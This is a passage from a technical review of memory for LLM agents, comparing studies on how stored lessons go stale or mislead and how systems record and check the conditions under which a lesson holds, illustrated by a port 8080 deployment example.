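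The past experience consisted of near-optimal routes from a planning program. Tang and colleagues gave it to the model in these forms:

- Working memory: only the last six steps of the current attempt. This is the baseline without history, and all the other forms include it too.
- Full context: the recorded actions with up to 40 images from along the way.
- Summary: a text about item locations, landmarks and routes.
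- Semantic: a text of general advice on finding things and getting around.
- Hybrid: the summary and semantic texts together.
- Episodic: a local piece of a past trajectory. The program finds the stored image most like the current view and shows the model up to six actions that followed it.

The test cases varied in starting position, number of demonstrations, and whether a passage was blocked. An alternative route always existed. The figures are percentages of cases solved.

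| Memory | Original start, 1 demonstration | New start, 1 demonstration | New start, 4 demonstrations | New start, 4 demonstrations, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory (no history) | 15.2 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Full context | 95.3 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| Summary | 43.0 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 17.3 |
| Semantic | 15.0 | 19.7 | 17.0 | 4.3 |
| Hybrid | 39.0 | 38.0 | not tested | not tested |
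| Episodic | 100.0 | 51.7 | 66.0 | 37.0 |

With episodic memory, the agent solved 100% of cases from the original start but only 51.7% from a new start. The new start was no harder, and perhaps slightly easier, since the agent without history improved from 15.2% to 22.3%. Much of the perfect score came from copying the retrieved actions. When Tang and colleagues showed the retrieved images without the actions, success at the original start fell to 49%.

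The success rate with summaries barely changed when the agent began at a new start. A description of which rack holds the boxes is still correct from the other end of the building, but a list of turns is not. However, summaries had a much lower success rate to begin with, and with one demonstration both trajectory forms still did slightly better at the new start. In a separate comparison, the agent always began at the original start and the demonstration began elsewhere. Episodic memory solved 90.0% of cases when the demonstration began nearby and 43.0% when it began in a distant aisle, while summaries solved 46.7% and 45.7%.

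Blocking a passage reversed part of this pattern. Agents using summaries kept only 39% of their earlier success, compared with 56% for those using episodic memory and 58% for those using full context. The summaries still had the right item locations, but some of their routes were now wrong.

Tang and colleagues also measured what happened at the obstacle. Suppose that in $B$ of $N$ cases the agent tries at least once to enter a newly blocked cell, and that it goes on to solve $R$ of those $B$ cases. As percentages, the follow rate and the recovery rate are then

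$$\text{Follow} = 100 \times \frac{B}{N}, \qquad \text{Recovery} = 100 \times \frac{R}{B}$$

| Memory | Follow rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (no history) | 64.7 | 11.8 |
| Full context | 71.0 | 30.5 |
| Summary | 80.3 | 15.3 |
| Semantic | 59.0 | 6.3 |
| Episodic | 63.3 | 29.6 |

The name "follow rate" is a little misleading, because the agent without history had no old route to follow and still tried a blocked cell in 64.7% of episodes. The blocked passage lay on a good route to the goal, so any agent heading that way was likely to meet it. Only the excess over 64.7% can count as evidence of following old advice. That excess is about 16 percentage points for summaries, 6 for full context and zero for episodic memory.

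The baseline agent, which had no history, also fell from 22.3% to 10.0% of cases solved when the passage closed. The agent with episodic memory lost 29.0 points, 16.7 more than the baseline, and outdated history may explain the difference. It still solved 37.0% of cases against the baseline's 10.0%, so a partly outdated memory was much better than none. Only the agent with semantic memory did worse than the baseline, and it was already behind before the passage closed.

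Episodic memory beat full context by 9 points on the blocked routes, and its lead came from cases in which the agent never touched the blockage. After hitting it, agents recovered about equally often with either form of memory, in roughly 30% of cases. This suggests that a better memory could gain most by helping the model revise a plan that has just failed, which neither form did much. A model with its reasoning switched on might revise better, but a test of one model in one warehouse can't show whether it would.

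### Facts about a person

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill: whether an assistant notices that something it remembers about a user is no longer true. Each of its 400 scenarios puts two statements into a long chat history. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball, but never says they have stopped cycling. In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute, such as the city where the user lives. In the other half, as with the broken leg, the assistant has to work out that one change affects something else.

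Each scenario comes with three kinds of question:

- State resolution asks directly about the old fact. Does the user still cycle to work?
- Premise resistance takes the old fact for granted. Since the user cycles every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Implicit policy adaptation mentions neither statement. Can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. It scored 92% for state resolution, 71% for policy adaptation and 30% for premise resistance on the easier half, and 69%, 55% and 14% on the harder half. So a model can correctly identify a fact as out of date when asked, yet still go along with a request that assumes the fact is current.

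Retrieving the new statement wasn't enough either. The memory system LightMem retrieved it in 77.5% of the cases with direct or misleading questions. In those cases, it still failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the misleading ones.

Scores have since risen. CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues that marks old facts as outdated when new ones arrive, reached 68.0% with a much weaker model. *TRACE* (2026) reports scores of about 90% with a Gemini model on two of the three parts of the harder half, though under a different protocol.

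For advice about actions, STALE is informative about one step, letting newer evidence override an older record. A deployment agent needs this skill after reading "payments moved to port 8080" in yesterday's log. But STALE always includes the evidence in the history, whereas an environment can change without leaving a record. The assistant in STALE also never acts, so it gets no error message and can't look anything up. Finally, every scenario contains an outdated fact, so a system could distrust everything old without being penalized. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tests both correcting what has changed and keeping what hasn't. Its agents kept much of the valid content but left some outdated content uncorrected.

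### Records from one kind of task, used on another

An agent's memory usually fills up with several kinds of task, and each can interfere with the others even if the world stays the same. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, gave an agent 200 tasks of kind A and then 200 of kind B, with one growing memory. They tested it on 100 held-out tasks of each kind. Two differences in accuracy describe the result:

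$$\text{Forward} = \text{Acc}_B(A \to B) - \text{Acc}_B(B), \qquad \text{Backward} = \text{Acc}_A(A \to B) - \text{Acc}_A(A)$$

The brackets show which tasks filled the memory. Forward transfer is how the earlier records affect the later kind of task, and backward transfer is how the later records affect the earlier kind.

In ALFWorld, a household simulation, kind A was "put X in Y" and kind B was "put a clean X in Y". These are good look-alikes because the requests differ by one word, which adds a step. With full trajectories as records, the agent solved 80.5% of the B tasks when the memory held only B records and 71.0% when it also held A records. With general lessons as records, adding those from A raised the success rate on B tasks from 65.5% to 72.0%. In one failure with trajectories, the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge and recalled a task that needed no washing. It reasoned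 that a bowl on the dining table was probably clean and didn't wash it.

The comparison here is with a memory of B tasks only. The agent solved 54% of the B tasks without any memory, and 17 points more even with the mixed trajectories. Hu and colleagues also split the test tasks by whether the agent could solve them without memory. Adding A records to the trajectories raised success by 4.6 points on the tasks it could already solve and cut success by 26.1 points on the others. In the paired test's terms, the A records mostly prevented rescues and broke few tasks. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, the agent solved 46.0% of tasks with the mixed trajectories and 49% without memory. That would be real negative transfer, but with two runs of 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

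An agent can get worse at earlier tasks without deleting anything from memory. In BabyAI, a version of the memory that stored each lesson separately had the best forward transfer, a gain of 15.0 points, and the worst backward transfer, a loss of 10.0 points. The later tasks all asked the agent to find an object, so they filled the memory with near-identical advice about searching. Retrieval then returned this advice instead of the earlier lessons. The large forward gain also came from a low starting point. With this version, the agent solved 32.0% of the newer tasks using only records from those tasks and 47.0% when it also had records from the earlier ones. A version that kept each task's lessons in one bundle reached 55.0%.

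### A minimum test set

These results suggest five conditions. The middle column shows how each one applies to the lesson from March, "if port 8080 is in use, kill the process on that port".

| Condition | Example | What a good memory does |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | A leftover test server holds the port again | Solves more tasks, or the same tasks in fewer steps |
| New start | The same, but the agent begins on another machine and must connect first | Keeps most of the gain |
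| Changed environment | The live payment system now holds the port | Causes no more wrong actions than having no memory |
| Look-alike task | The error names port 8080, but a firewall is the cause | Breaks no more tasks than a second run without memory does |
| No applicable record | The disk is full, and no record concerns disks | Scores the same as having no memory |

Each condition needs its own runs without memory because the baseline also changes, as it did in the warehouse. The last condition is easy to forget, but it tests whether an agent can abstain, since plain retrieval still returns something there.

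The changed condition should include some changes that don't matter. Ren and Zhang altered data in 678 of their tasks without changing the right answer. Without such tasks, a system that throws away its memory at any sign of change would look safe in testing, but it would lose most of the benefit of memory in actual use.

With five conditions and 100 tasks per condition, the set takes 1,500 runs if each task is run twice without memory and once with it. The tester should report the result for each condition separately, because their average depends mostly on how many tasks of each kind the set contains.

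## Recording the conditions under which a lesson holds

An agent can notice that a remembered action no longer applies only if it knows what the action depended on. These conditions are easiest to record right after the original task, while the agent still has the trajectory and can inspect the environment.

### What to store

In the port example, the agent stored only one piece of advice in March: if port 8080 is in use, kill the process on it and retry. The same experience could have gone into memory like this:

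| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | Deploying the web service fails with the error "port 8080 is already in use" |
| Action | Kill the process on port 8080, then deploy again |
| Observed result | The process was a leftover test server. After the kill, the deployment succeeded |
| Conditions of use | The process on port 8080 is a test server, and no other program is connected to it |
| Source | The full trajectory of the March deployment, on the first machine |
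| Date | 12 March, when the agent last saw the action work |

In June the agent can look up the process, find the payment system, and reject the advice. The agent uses the situation field to retrieve the lesson and the conditions field to check later whether it applies. A person or a model can use the observed result and the source to work out whether the conditions were right. The date should be that of the observation, not the last edit.

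Good conditions are hard to write. "Port 8080 is in use" was true in both March and June, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. "Killing the process is safe" does, but it only restates the question. The prompt that *COUNTERMEM* uses for writing records has a sensible rule that a condition must be checkable on the new task and "must be able to be FALSE for a task that looks similar". The model may also write "none", and the program then treats the record as valid everywhere. That default is risky because a condition may exist even when the model fails to find one.

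*EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a field for the intended outcome. Its agents do household tasks in simulation. Each record covers one subgoal, such as picking up a hammer, and has four parts: SUBGOAL, REQUIRES (the conditions), POLICY (what to do) and PRODUCES (what the agent must observe before it counts the subgoal as done). The format also makes failures worth recording, because the agent can store "avoid this action when these conditions hold". On 300 tasks in EB-Habitat, a benchmark for moving objects around a home, the success rate was 62.7% with records from successful attempts alone and 68.0% when records from failed attempts were added.

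The agent solved 50.0% of the same tasks with no records and 58.3% when it chose records by similarity alone. Checking REQUIRES before using a record raised success to 64.3%, and the full system, which also checks PRODUCES afterwards, reached 68.0%. Checking outcomes but not conditions gave only 56.7%. The full system solved 62 tasks that the agent had failed without records, and failed 8 that it had solved without them.

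### Testing a correction before storing it

An agent that writes a lesson after a failure is usually guessing at what would have worked. *COUNTERMEM* tests the guess first. It works on tasks where a program can check the result, such as proofs, code repairs and database queries.

Suppose a question asks for people aged at least 18, and the agent writes a query in SQL, a database language, with the condition `age > 18`. This leaves out everyone who is exactly 18. The method then goes through these steps:

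1. Propose alternatives. The model suggests up to four local edits, each changing one part of the failed action. One of them is `age >= 18`.
2. Test them. The program tries each edit from a copy of the state in which the original action failed, here the same database.
3. Keep what helps. An edit qualifies if it improves the result by more than a small margin. The program rejects edits that mostly repeat or contradict stored advice, and it keeps at most 200 records.
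4. Attach the requirement. The model writes a record with the situation (a threshold may leave out its boundary value), both actions, both results and the condition. Here the condition is that the question asks for "at least" the threshold and that the data types are compatible. The program adds the source task's identifier and a running score of how later uses turned out.

The improvement in the third step is

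$$\Delta(a') = U(H(s, a')) - U(H(s, a))$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the failed action and $a'$ the edited one. $H$ runs an action and checks the outcome, and $U$ turns that outcome into a score from 0 to 1. The margin is 0.05. An edit that passes more tests can therefore qualify even if it doesn't solve the whole task. A query that merely runs without an error doesn't qualify, because the program compares its output with a reference answer.

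On a later task, the model drafts an action before it sees any memory. The program drops the records whose conditions don't fit, and a small trained network picks one of up to three remaining records, or none. The model may then revise its draft. If the new question asks for people strictly above 18, `age > 18` is correct, and applying the old correction would make the query wrong.

The look-alike test used 60 pairs of tasks like these two. The agent solved 49.8% of the look-alike tasks with *COUNTERMEM* and 36.4% with ReasoningBank, whose lessons have no condition field. Using a record made the outcome worse 11.8% of the time with *COUNTERMEM* and 27.6% of the time with ReasoningBank. Removing the condition field from *COUNTERMEM* raised its rate to 34.2%. On ordinary tasks, removing the field raised the rate only from 4.2% to 6.1%, so a developer who tests on ordinary tasks could easily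 conclude that conditions aren't worth recording.

Two details of the design limit the conclusions these numbers support. Without the field, the program no longer filtered by condition and the model no longer saw the condition in its prompt, and either change could account for the harm. A model also generated the look-alike tasks, and the program kept only those where its own check found the stored condition false, so real look-alikes may be harder to recognize.

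A correct record is also of little use when applied to the wrong decision. In another experiment, the program shuffled valid records among decisions. Compared with no retrieval, the shuffled records lowered two agents' results by 1.1 and 0.9 points, while properly matched records raised them by 18.5 and 8.2 points. Testing the corrections also mattered, since the same agents gained only 5.2 and 2.1 points with untested corrections in memory.

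Recording conditions and testing lessons does not prevent all harm. In 120 paired runs on formal verification, where the agent must write programs with machine-checked proofs, 17 tasks succeeded only with the memory and 11 only without it.

The method needs an executable check and a state that it can copy or reset. A deployment agent can rarely copy a live payment system, kill a process in the copy and count the lost payments. The check also has to cover whatever might go wrong. If it tests only whether the deployment succeeded, an agent that kills the payment process can still get a perfect score. Nobody has compared the trained selector with a simpler fixed rule, which might work as well. The reported token savings of 8% to 42% don't account for training the selector.

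Another gap, which matters more when the situation has changed, is that the program tests the action but not the condition. It confirms that `>=` works better than `>` on one question, and the model then infers that the words "at least" are the reason. That inference is easy in SQL, but many things were true when killing the process worked in March, and a single success can't show which of them mattered.

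### How repeated summarizing removes conditions

Even a well-chosen condition can disappear if a model keeps rewriting its own notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed one set of notes on ALFWorld's household chores through 200 rewrites. GPT-5.4 wrote the first ten entries. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then repeatedly rewrote the full set, reading six new trajectory summaries each time.

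After 20 rewrites, the notes still separated kinds of task and recommended the desk lamp for tasks that ask the agent to examine an object in light. After 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 entries omitted that condition and contained some version of "always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching", though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involve examining anything under a lamp.

The largest of the three models that used these notes solved 41 of the 48 tasks with the original ten entries, 22 with the final entries, and 19 with no notes. In a related run, a single rewrite merged 50 entries into one, and the same model then solved 24 tasks, down from 37.

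Using a stronger model to write the notes doesn't fix this. Zhang and colleagues also used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model has to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then updated its notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions, and after ten rounds it could solve only about half of the same puzzles. When it instead summarized all the solutions in one pass, it still solved all 19.

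Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved inflates its starting score, so a second experiment is more informative. It used 33 puzzles and ten runs, and average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of memory updates.

Agents with full control over their own notes show a milder version of the problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, 80% at its best point with memory and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it scored without memory. Each peak is the best of several measurements, so some decline from it would be likely by chance alone.

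To find out which part of the updating does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change while it processed the same stream of puzzles:

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old entries | 43.2 |
| Only adds entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes entries but never edits them | 64.0 |
| Only adds entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
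| Keeps the raw trajectories and writes no lessons | 76.6 |

Deleting entries did less harm than editing them. Hiding the old entries also helped, probably because an early mistake otherwise shapes later notes. Zhang and colleagues identify three causes of the loss: missing conditions, lumping unrelated tasks together, and fitting the notes too closely to a few examples. These scores don't show how much of the loss comes from missing conditions. Raw trajectories also aren't always the best form. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 74% of tasks with lessons from a method called ACE and at most 70% with trajectories.

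A developer can store a lesson's conditions in a field that the summarizer isn't allowed to edit, add new records instead of rewriting old ones, and keep the source trajectory. If a condition is lost, the trajectory may be the only place to recover it from.

### Keeping the episodes and discarding the advice

Deleting a bad rule doesn't necessarily get rid of it. Suppose the deployment agent follows "kill whatever is on port 8080" through April and May and stores the trajectories, and someone then deletes the rule. The next time the model extracts lessons from those trajectories, it finds several successful kills and writes the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

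The mechanism is plausible, but their evidence for it is thin. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 points less often than tasks that didn't. They then looked at new rules written from trajectories in which an older rule had been in the prompt. In most of the six settings, the new rules were flagged more often when one of the older rules was flagged, by up to 55 points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because the agent may retrieve certain rules mostly on tasks it would fail anyway.

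Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores what happened and never stores the advice. For each new task, the agent does the following:

1. It looks up how similar earlier tasks went and chooses one of four modes. It can read old trajectories directly, extract action patterns from successes, extract a plan from successes, or extract warnings from failures.
2. It retrieves up to five trajectories suited to that mode. For warnings, it may add one success as a contrast.
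3. Unless it is reading the trajectories directly, it makes one extra model call to write guidance for this task.
4. It acts, stores the new trajectory and its outcome, and throws the guidance away.

The choice of mode normally goes to the highest value of

$$\hat{r}(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

Here $\hat{r}(\mu)$ is the average reward of mode $\mu$ on the $N$ most similar earlier tasks, with more weight on closer and more recent ones. A success adds 1 to the reward, and an extra model call subtracts 0.05. The second term is larger for modes that the agent has rarely tried. In it, $n_\mu$ is how many of those $N$ tasks used the mode, and $c$ is 0.5. With ten similar tasks, a mode used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used four times gets 0.38.

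In a constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg. In one retrieved failure, an earlier agent tried to heat a tomato that it wasn't holding. From this the model writes "Do NOT heat <object> unless you are holding it", a precondition that a summary of successes could leave out.

Wang and colleagues tested three models in three simulated environments. The average success rate was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored trajectories, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both trajectories and lessons. Anti-Persistence makes extra model calls, but the agent still averaged about 9.3 calls per task, against 9.5 with stored trajectories, partly because some of its attempts were shorter.

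A more direct comparison used the same system but stored the guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it. Discarding was better in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

Throwing everything away wastes reliable knowledge, and careful review can improve stored lessons. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rate of a lessons-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 vetted each lesson before storage. But adding such vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

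None of this updates an old trajectory. The rules of the test environments never changed, so the gains come from generalizing better, not from detecting change. If the March trajectory contains only the error, the kill command and the successful deployment, the model will derive the same bad advice from it in June. The trajectory has to include the name of the process, so the agent has to look up the name before killing the process.

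### Letting the writer inspect the world

Sometimes the fact that determines whether a lesson applies isn't in the trajectory. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at Microsoft, in which the agent that writes the memory can look for it elsewhere. One agent does the task and can only read the memory. After each task, a second agent, the curator, receives the trajectory and the grade and decides what to store. Each record has a category, a confidence level, a scope and a one-sentence lesson.

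In the version they call environment probing, the curator also has read-only access to the task's tools, such as a database connection. It works in three stages:

1. Propose a lesson.
2. Probe whatever is uncertain about it. The curator can look for a counterexample, try the rule on data that the first agent never touched, or check whether a required precondition holds.
3. Commit the result by saving the lesson, narrowing its scope, correcting an older record or storing nothing.

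The main test had 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. After question 20, the tables and columns changed without warning. All roles used GPT-5.4, and each version ran five times. A correct answer scored $1 - q/15$, where $q$ is the number of database queries the agent made, and a wrong answer scored zero. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Memory | Correct (%) | Total score | Queries per question |
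|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 ± 4 | 8.60 ± 0.83 | 8.8 |
| Curator without probing | 70 ± 16 | 20.00 ± 6.52 | 5.6 |
| Curator with probing | 73 ± 5 | 22.60 ± 2.07 | 4.7 |

Most of the main result, a rise from 39% to 73%, comes from having a memory at all. Probing added 3 points of accuracy and 2.6 points of score, and the intervals overlap. On a version of the test without the database change, probing raised the average score per question from 0.673 to 0.748 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.696 to 0.721 with Claude Opus 4.7. It also helped in five of six sets of consulting tasks. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is uncertain. The reported costs exclude the curator's work, which includes the extra probing.

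The records show more clearly what probing can do. Without it, one curator stored a warning that a certain average gave the wrong answer, but not what to compute instead. Another record, also made without probing, still named a table, `attrs_g3`, that no longer existed after the change. With probing, the curator stored the table's new name and the filters to use with it. These examples don't show how often the difference occurs, because Suresh and colleagues picked them to illustrate it.

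Probing is the only method here that tests the scope of a lesson as well as the action. It needs read-only tools, and without them the curator has to rely on the trajectory. It also shows only what is true at the time of the probe. In March, a curator could have checked port 8080 on every machine, found payments running on the second one, and limited the lesson to leftover test servers on the first. That check could not have shown that the first machine would also be handling payments by June.

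## Comparing those conditions with the current situation

Writing down a lesson's conditions helps only if a program or a model later compares them with the current situation to work out whether the lesson applies. This check usually happens after retrieval has returned a few records on the right subject and before any of them are added to the prompt.

### Holds, fails or unknown

An agent sees only part of the world, so a condition can be unknown as well as true or false. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a system that turns experts' know-how into records for agents, treats the three cases differently:

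| Condition | The record | The action it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Enters the prompt | May run |
| Fails | Stays out of the prompt | Does not run |
| Unknown | Enters the prompt and can trigger a question or a request for an observation | Waits until the agent knows |

Most records have several conditions. If a failed condition counts as 0, an unknown one as ½ and a true one as 1, the value of the whole record is the lowest value among its conditions:

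$$v(\text{record}) = \min_i v(c_i), \qquad v(\text{not } c) = 1 - v(c)$$

One failed condition therefore rules a record out, even if the others are unknown. The second formula means that the opposite of an unknown condition is also unknown. This is easy to get wrong with conditions phrased as warnings. Suppose a record has the warning "avoid if the process handles live traffic", and nobody has checked whether it does. A program that rejects records only when a warning is confirmed to apply will let this one through.

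The improved port 8080 record has two conditions, that the process on the port is a test server and that no other program is connected to it. In June the agent has a request to deploy and an error message, which shows that the port is in use but doesn't identify the process. Both conditions are therefore unknown, and the record's value is ½. The record enters the prompt, but the agent must not run the kill command yet. If the agent then finds the payment system on the port, the first condition fails and the record is dropped. If it finds a test server, the record's value stays ½ until the agent has also checked for connections.

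*KUPAS MASTER* requires a check before each action, because a new observation can show that a condition that held at the start of the task no longer holds. For example, a colleague might connect to the test server while the agent is still building the release.

### Matching conditions with a program

The strictest kind of check puts the conditions and the current situation into the same formal vocabulary and has a program compare them. *Analytic Concept-Centric Memory for Agentic Embodied Manipulation* (2026) does this for a robot arm. Vision software finds objects and their parts in camera images. The program then records facts about them in a graph, such as which object is inside another and whether a door is open. The robot may use a stored skill $u$ only if

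$$\text{Applicable}(u, G_t) = \mathbb{1}[\text{pre}(u) \subseteq \text{state}(G_t)]$$

equals 1. Here $\text{pre}(u)$ is the skill's set of preconditions and $\text{state}(G_t)$ is the set of facts in the graph at time $t$. The expression is 1 when every precondition is among those facts and 0 otherwise. For example, the robot needs an open door to put bread in a microwave. If the graph already lists the door as open, the robot can skip the door-opening skill.

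This comparison is exact and needs no model call, but it has only two outcomes, so a fact missing from the graph counts as false. If the door hasn't appeared on any camera, the program rules out both the skills that need it open and the skills that need it closed. This default is cautious, but it would also reject the port 8080 lesson unless another step had already recorded what was using the port.

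The graph is also a memory, so it can go stale. If someone closes the microwave door out of the cameras' view, the graph still lists it as open and the check passes.

On five tabletop tasks with a real robot, the average success rate was 84% with this memory and 56% with a memory of stored camera images. The gap was largest when the robot had to place a cube in the third of several cups, where the rates were 90% and 30%. But the two memories differ in almost every respect, and no experiment removed the precondition test alone. The most demanding part is producing the facts, which took five depth cameras, several vision models and a library of part templates. A software agent can often get its facts more easily, for example from a list of running processes.

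A program can also check that a fact is missing. *ReViM* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about long videos and learns how to search them. A "Known" condition requires a certain fact to be in the evidence so far, and an "Unknown" condition requires it to be absent. For example, if the agent has found a chase involving a rabbit but doesn't know the rabbit's color, a stored method can tell it to look at that scene more closely. When no stored method applies, the agent uses its own search request.

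Experience from other videos raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points on three benchmarks. This gain reflects the experience as a whole, not the matching alone. A language model still has to turn the video into facts, and if it misreads a scene, the program will match the conditions against the wrong facts.

### Asking a language model to judge

Most agents store conditions in ordinary language, so a model has to decide whether they hold. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, describe DiscernMem, a memory for teams of agents in which each agent has a role, such as critic. Every record belongs to one role and consists of a rule, a list of "use when" conditions and a list of "avoid when" conditions. The system handles each record as follows:

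1. Retrieve up to three of the role's records by similarity, comparing the current context with each rule and its "use when" conditions.
2. Have a model select at most one of them by relevance.
3. Put that record into the role's prompt with both lists. The agent in that role judges whether the rule applies.
4. After scoring the task, rerun the whole team once with only that record and once with no records. If the record lowered the score, a model checks whether the situation was outside its conditions. If so, it can add an "avoid when" condition. If not, it looks for a mistake in the rule itself.

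So only the model that is about to act judges whether the past experience applies before the action is taken. The separate check in the fourth step can only improve later uses.

In one case, a critic had a rule to keep only the directly credited director when a film listed several. The program retrieved this rule for a question about who composed the music for *Step Across the Border*. The critic accepted the correct answer, Fred Frith, when it didn't have the rule, but with the rule it treated the question as one about directors and rejected him. In the later check, no "use when" condition covered the question, so the system kept the rule unchanged.

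In another case, a puzzle about moving balls between rooms, a rule allowed the agent to drop a ball only if the target location was "reachable and valid", but the observations never contained that information. The agent repeatedly picked up and dropped the same ball, and its progress on the task fell from 75% to 50%. The system repaired the rule by deleting the clause. This was sensible because the agent had no way to check the condition in the puzzle, but deleting an unknown condition from the port 8080 record would be a serious mistake.

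The check after the task counts a use as within scope if at least one "use when" condition holds and no "avoid when" condition does. The two port conditions therefore have to go into a single entry, because if they were separate, the record would pass with only one of them true. An "avoid when" condition counts only if the evidence shows that it holds, so an unknown danger doesn't block the record.

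Hao and colleagues tested a version that hid the conditions from the agents, left the conditions out of the similarity score, and let roles receive each other's records. On 60 planning problems, the average progress score fell from 29.15 to 27.40. On 2,000 coding problems, with a different team design, the pass rate fell from 81.35% to 80.20%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the version changed three things at once, so it is uncertain how much the conditions contributed.

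The total benefit of this memory is also smaller than the gain in the main results. That gain is 12.76 points over no memory on the planning problems, but the no-memory score comes from an earlier paper. When Hao and colleagues ran their own system without any records in the prompt, it scored 26.43, which is 2.72 points lower than with memory.

The check before the action requires one short model call and some extra prompt text. Learning the conditions takes far more computation. If three roles each use one record, the system reruns the whole team four times after the task, and possibly more to test repairs. The system also never removes an "avoid when" condition, so one that is too broad permanently blocks good uses.

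Other systems use a separate model call to make this judgment before the agent acts. The selection prompt in *EvolvingBrain* (2026) instructs the model to reject material whose prerequisites no longer hold, prioritize current observations over older history, and explain why each selected item applies. A developer can inspect these explanations when something goes wrong.

### Falling back to the answer without experience

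A check can also protect an answer that the agent has already worked out without experience. Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, applies this to questions about long conversations and documents. The agent first searches the text and writes a base answer. Stored experience may then propose a change, such as shortening the answer or restoring an exact date, and the change has to pass four checks:

- Profile: this kind of experience suits the material. A method for tracking dates in chat logs may not suit a novel.
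- Contract: the new answer still has the form that the question asks for. Shortening can help with a "where" question and ruin the answer to a "why" question.
- Boundary: the change stays within the evidence. It may not add an unsupported year or reduce a full date to a year.
- Utility: this kind of change improved answers in other conversations.

Each check gives 1 or 0, and the program multiplies the results, so a single failure blocks the change. The program also treats uncertain changes as failures. If no proposed change passes, the program keeps the base answer.

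On 1,388 questions about long conversations, CAVE-Mem with GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 60.35. The next-best system, which searches without reusing experience, scored 54.50, and one that reuses experience without these checks scored 53.88. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, CAVE-Mem led the next-best system by only 1.87 points.

The checks don't explain all of these differences. In one setting of HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several facts, the experience step changed none of the answers, yet CAVE-Mem scored 2.17 points above the best other system. On a benchmark of questions about stories, the step changed 16 of 300 answers and raised the score from 38.73 to 39.37. Many of the corrections in the conversation test also concerned the form of an answer, which is a very different problem from detecting that a server has changed.

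For an agent that acts, the equivalent fallback is the action it would choose without the record. This fallback is often good. In Ren and Zhang's tests with altered data, the agent without memory almost never acted on the wrong target. But the agent has to draft that action before it reads the record, as the agent in *COUNTERMEM* does, and this requires an extra model call each time. An action that has already run may also be impossible to undo, whereas a question-answering system can safely discard a bad draft.

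### Linking lessons that point in opposite directions

Some dangerous records are easy to recognize because the memory also holds their opposite. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an agent can fail when it confuses the two. The study tested Hermes, an open-source agent framework with persistent memory, on ScienceWorld's simulated experiments. An agent without memory solved a family of tasks that involve finding a living thing. Hermes retrieved a detailed procedure for a similar-sounding but opposite goal and followed it step by step into a state that the simulator penalizes. It scored −100 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

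Zhu and colleagues don't name the procedure. ScienceWorld also has a task to find a non-living thing, which would fit the description. Across all 23 ScienceWorld tasks, Hermes averaged 48.3 with the smaller model and 55.8 with the larger one, compared with 75.7 and 80.6 for agents without memory.

Their own system, STRATA, has two defenses against such mix-ups. One is in the retrieval score. Each record has tags for its operation and object, and tag overlap makes up 30% of the score. Suppose the task is to cool tin and a record is about heating tin, with one operation tag and one object tag each. They share one of three distinct tags, so the tag part of the score is 0.10 instead of the 0.30 for a full match. That lowers the record's rank, but the agent may still retrieve it if there is nothing better.

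The other defense is a stored link called a contrast edge. The program links two records if their operations are opposites on a fixed list, which contains only two pairs, heat/cool and create/delete. The objects needn't match, because instructions for melting lead can also mislead an agent that has to freeze tin. When the agent retrieves one of the two records, the program adds the other to the prompt with a warning not to confuse them.

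The table gives average scores on ScienceWorld and success rates on the other two benchmarks, all with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Contrast links | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| Placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| Placed by rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

On ScienceWorld, STRATA without the links scored slightly below an agent with no memory. The links placed by rule did better than those placed by hand because the rule finds pairs that a person overlooks. The gain was small on WebArena, where few tasks have opposites on the list. Removing the tags lowered the average over all benchmarks from 72.9 to 59.8, while removing the links lowered it to 66.4.

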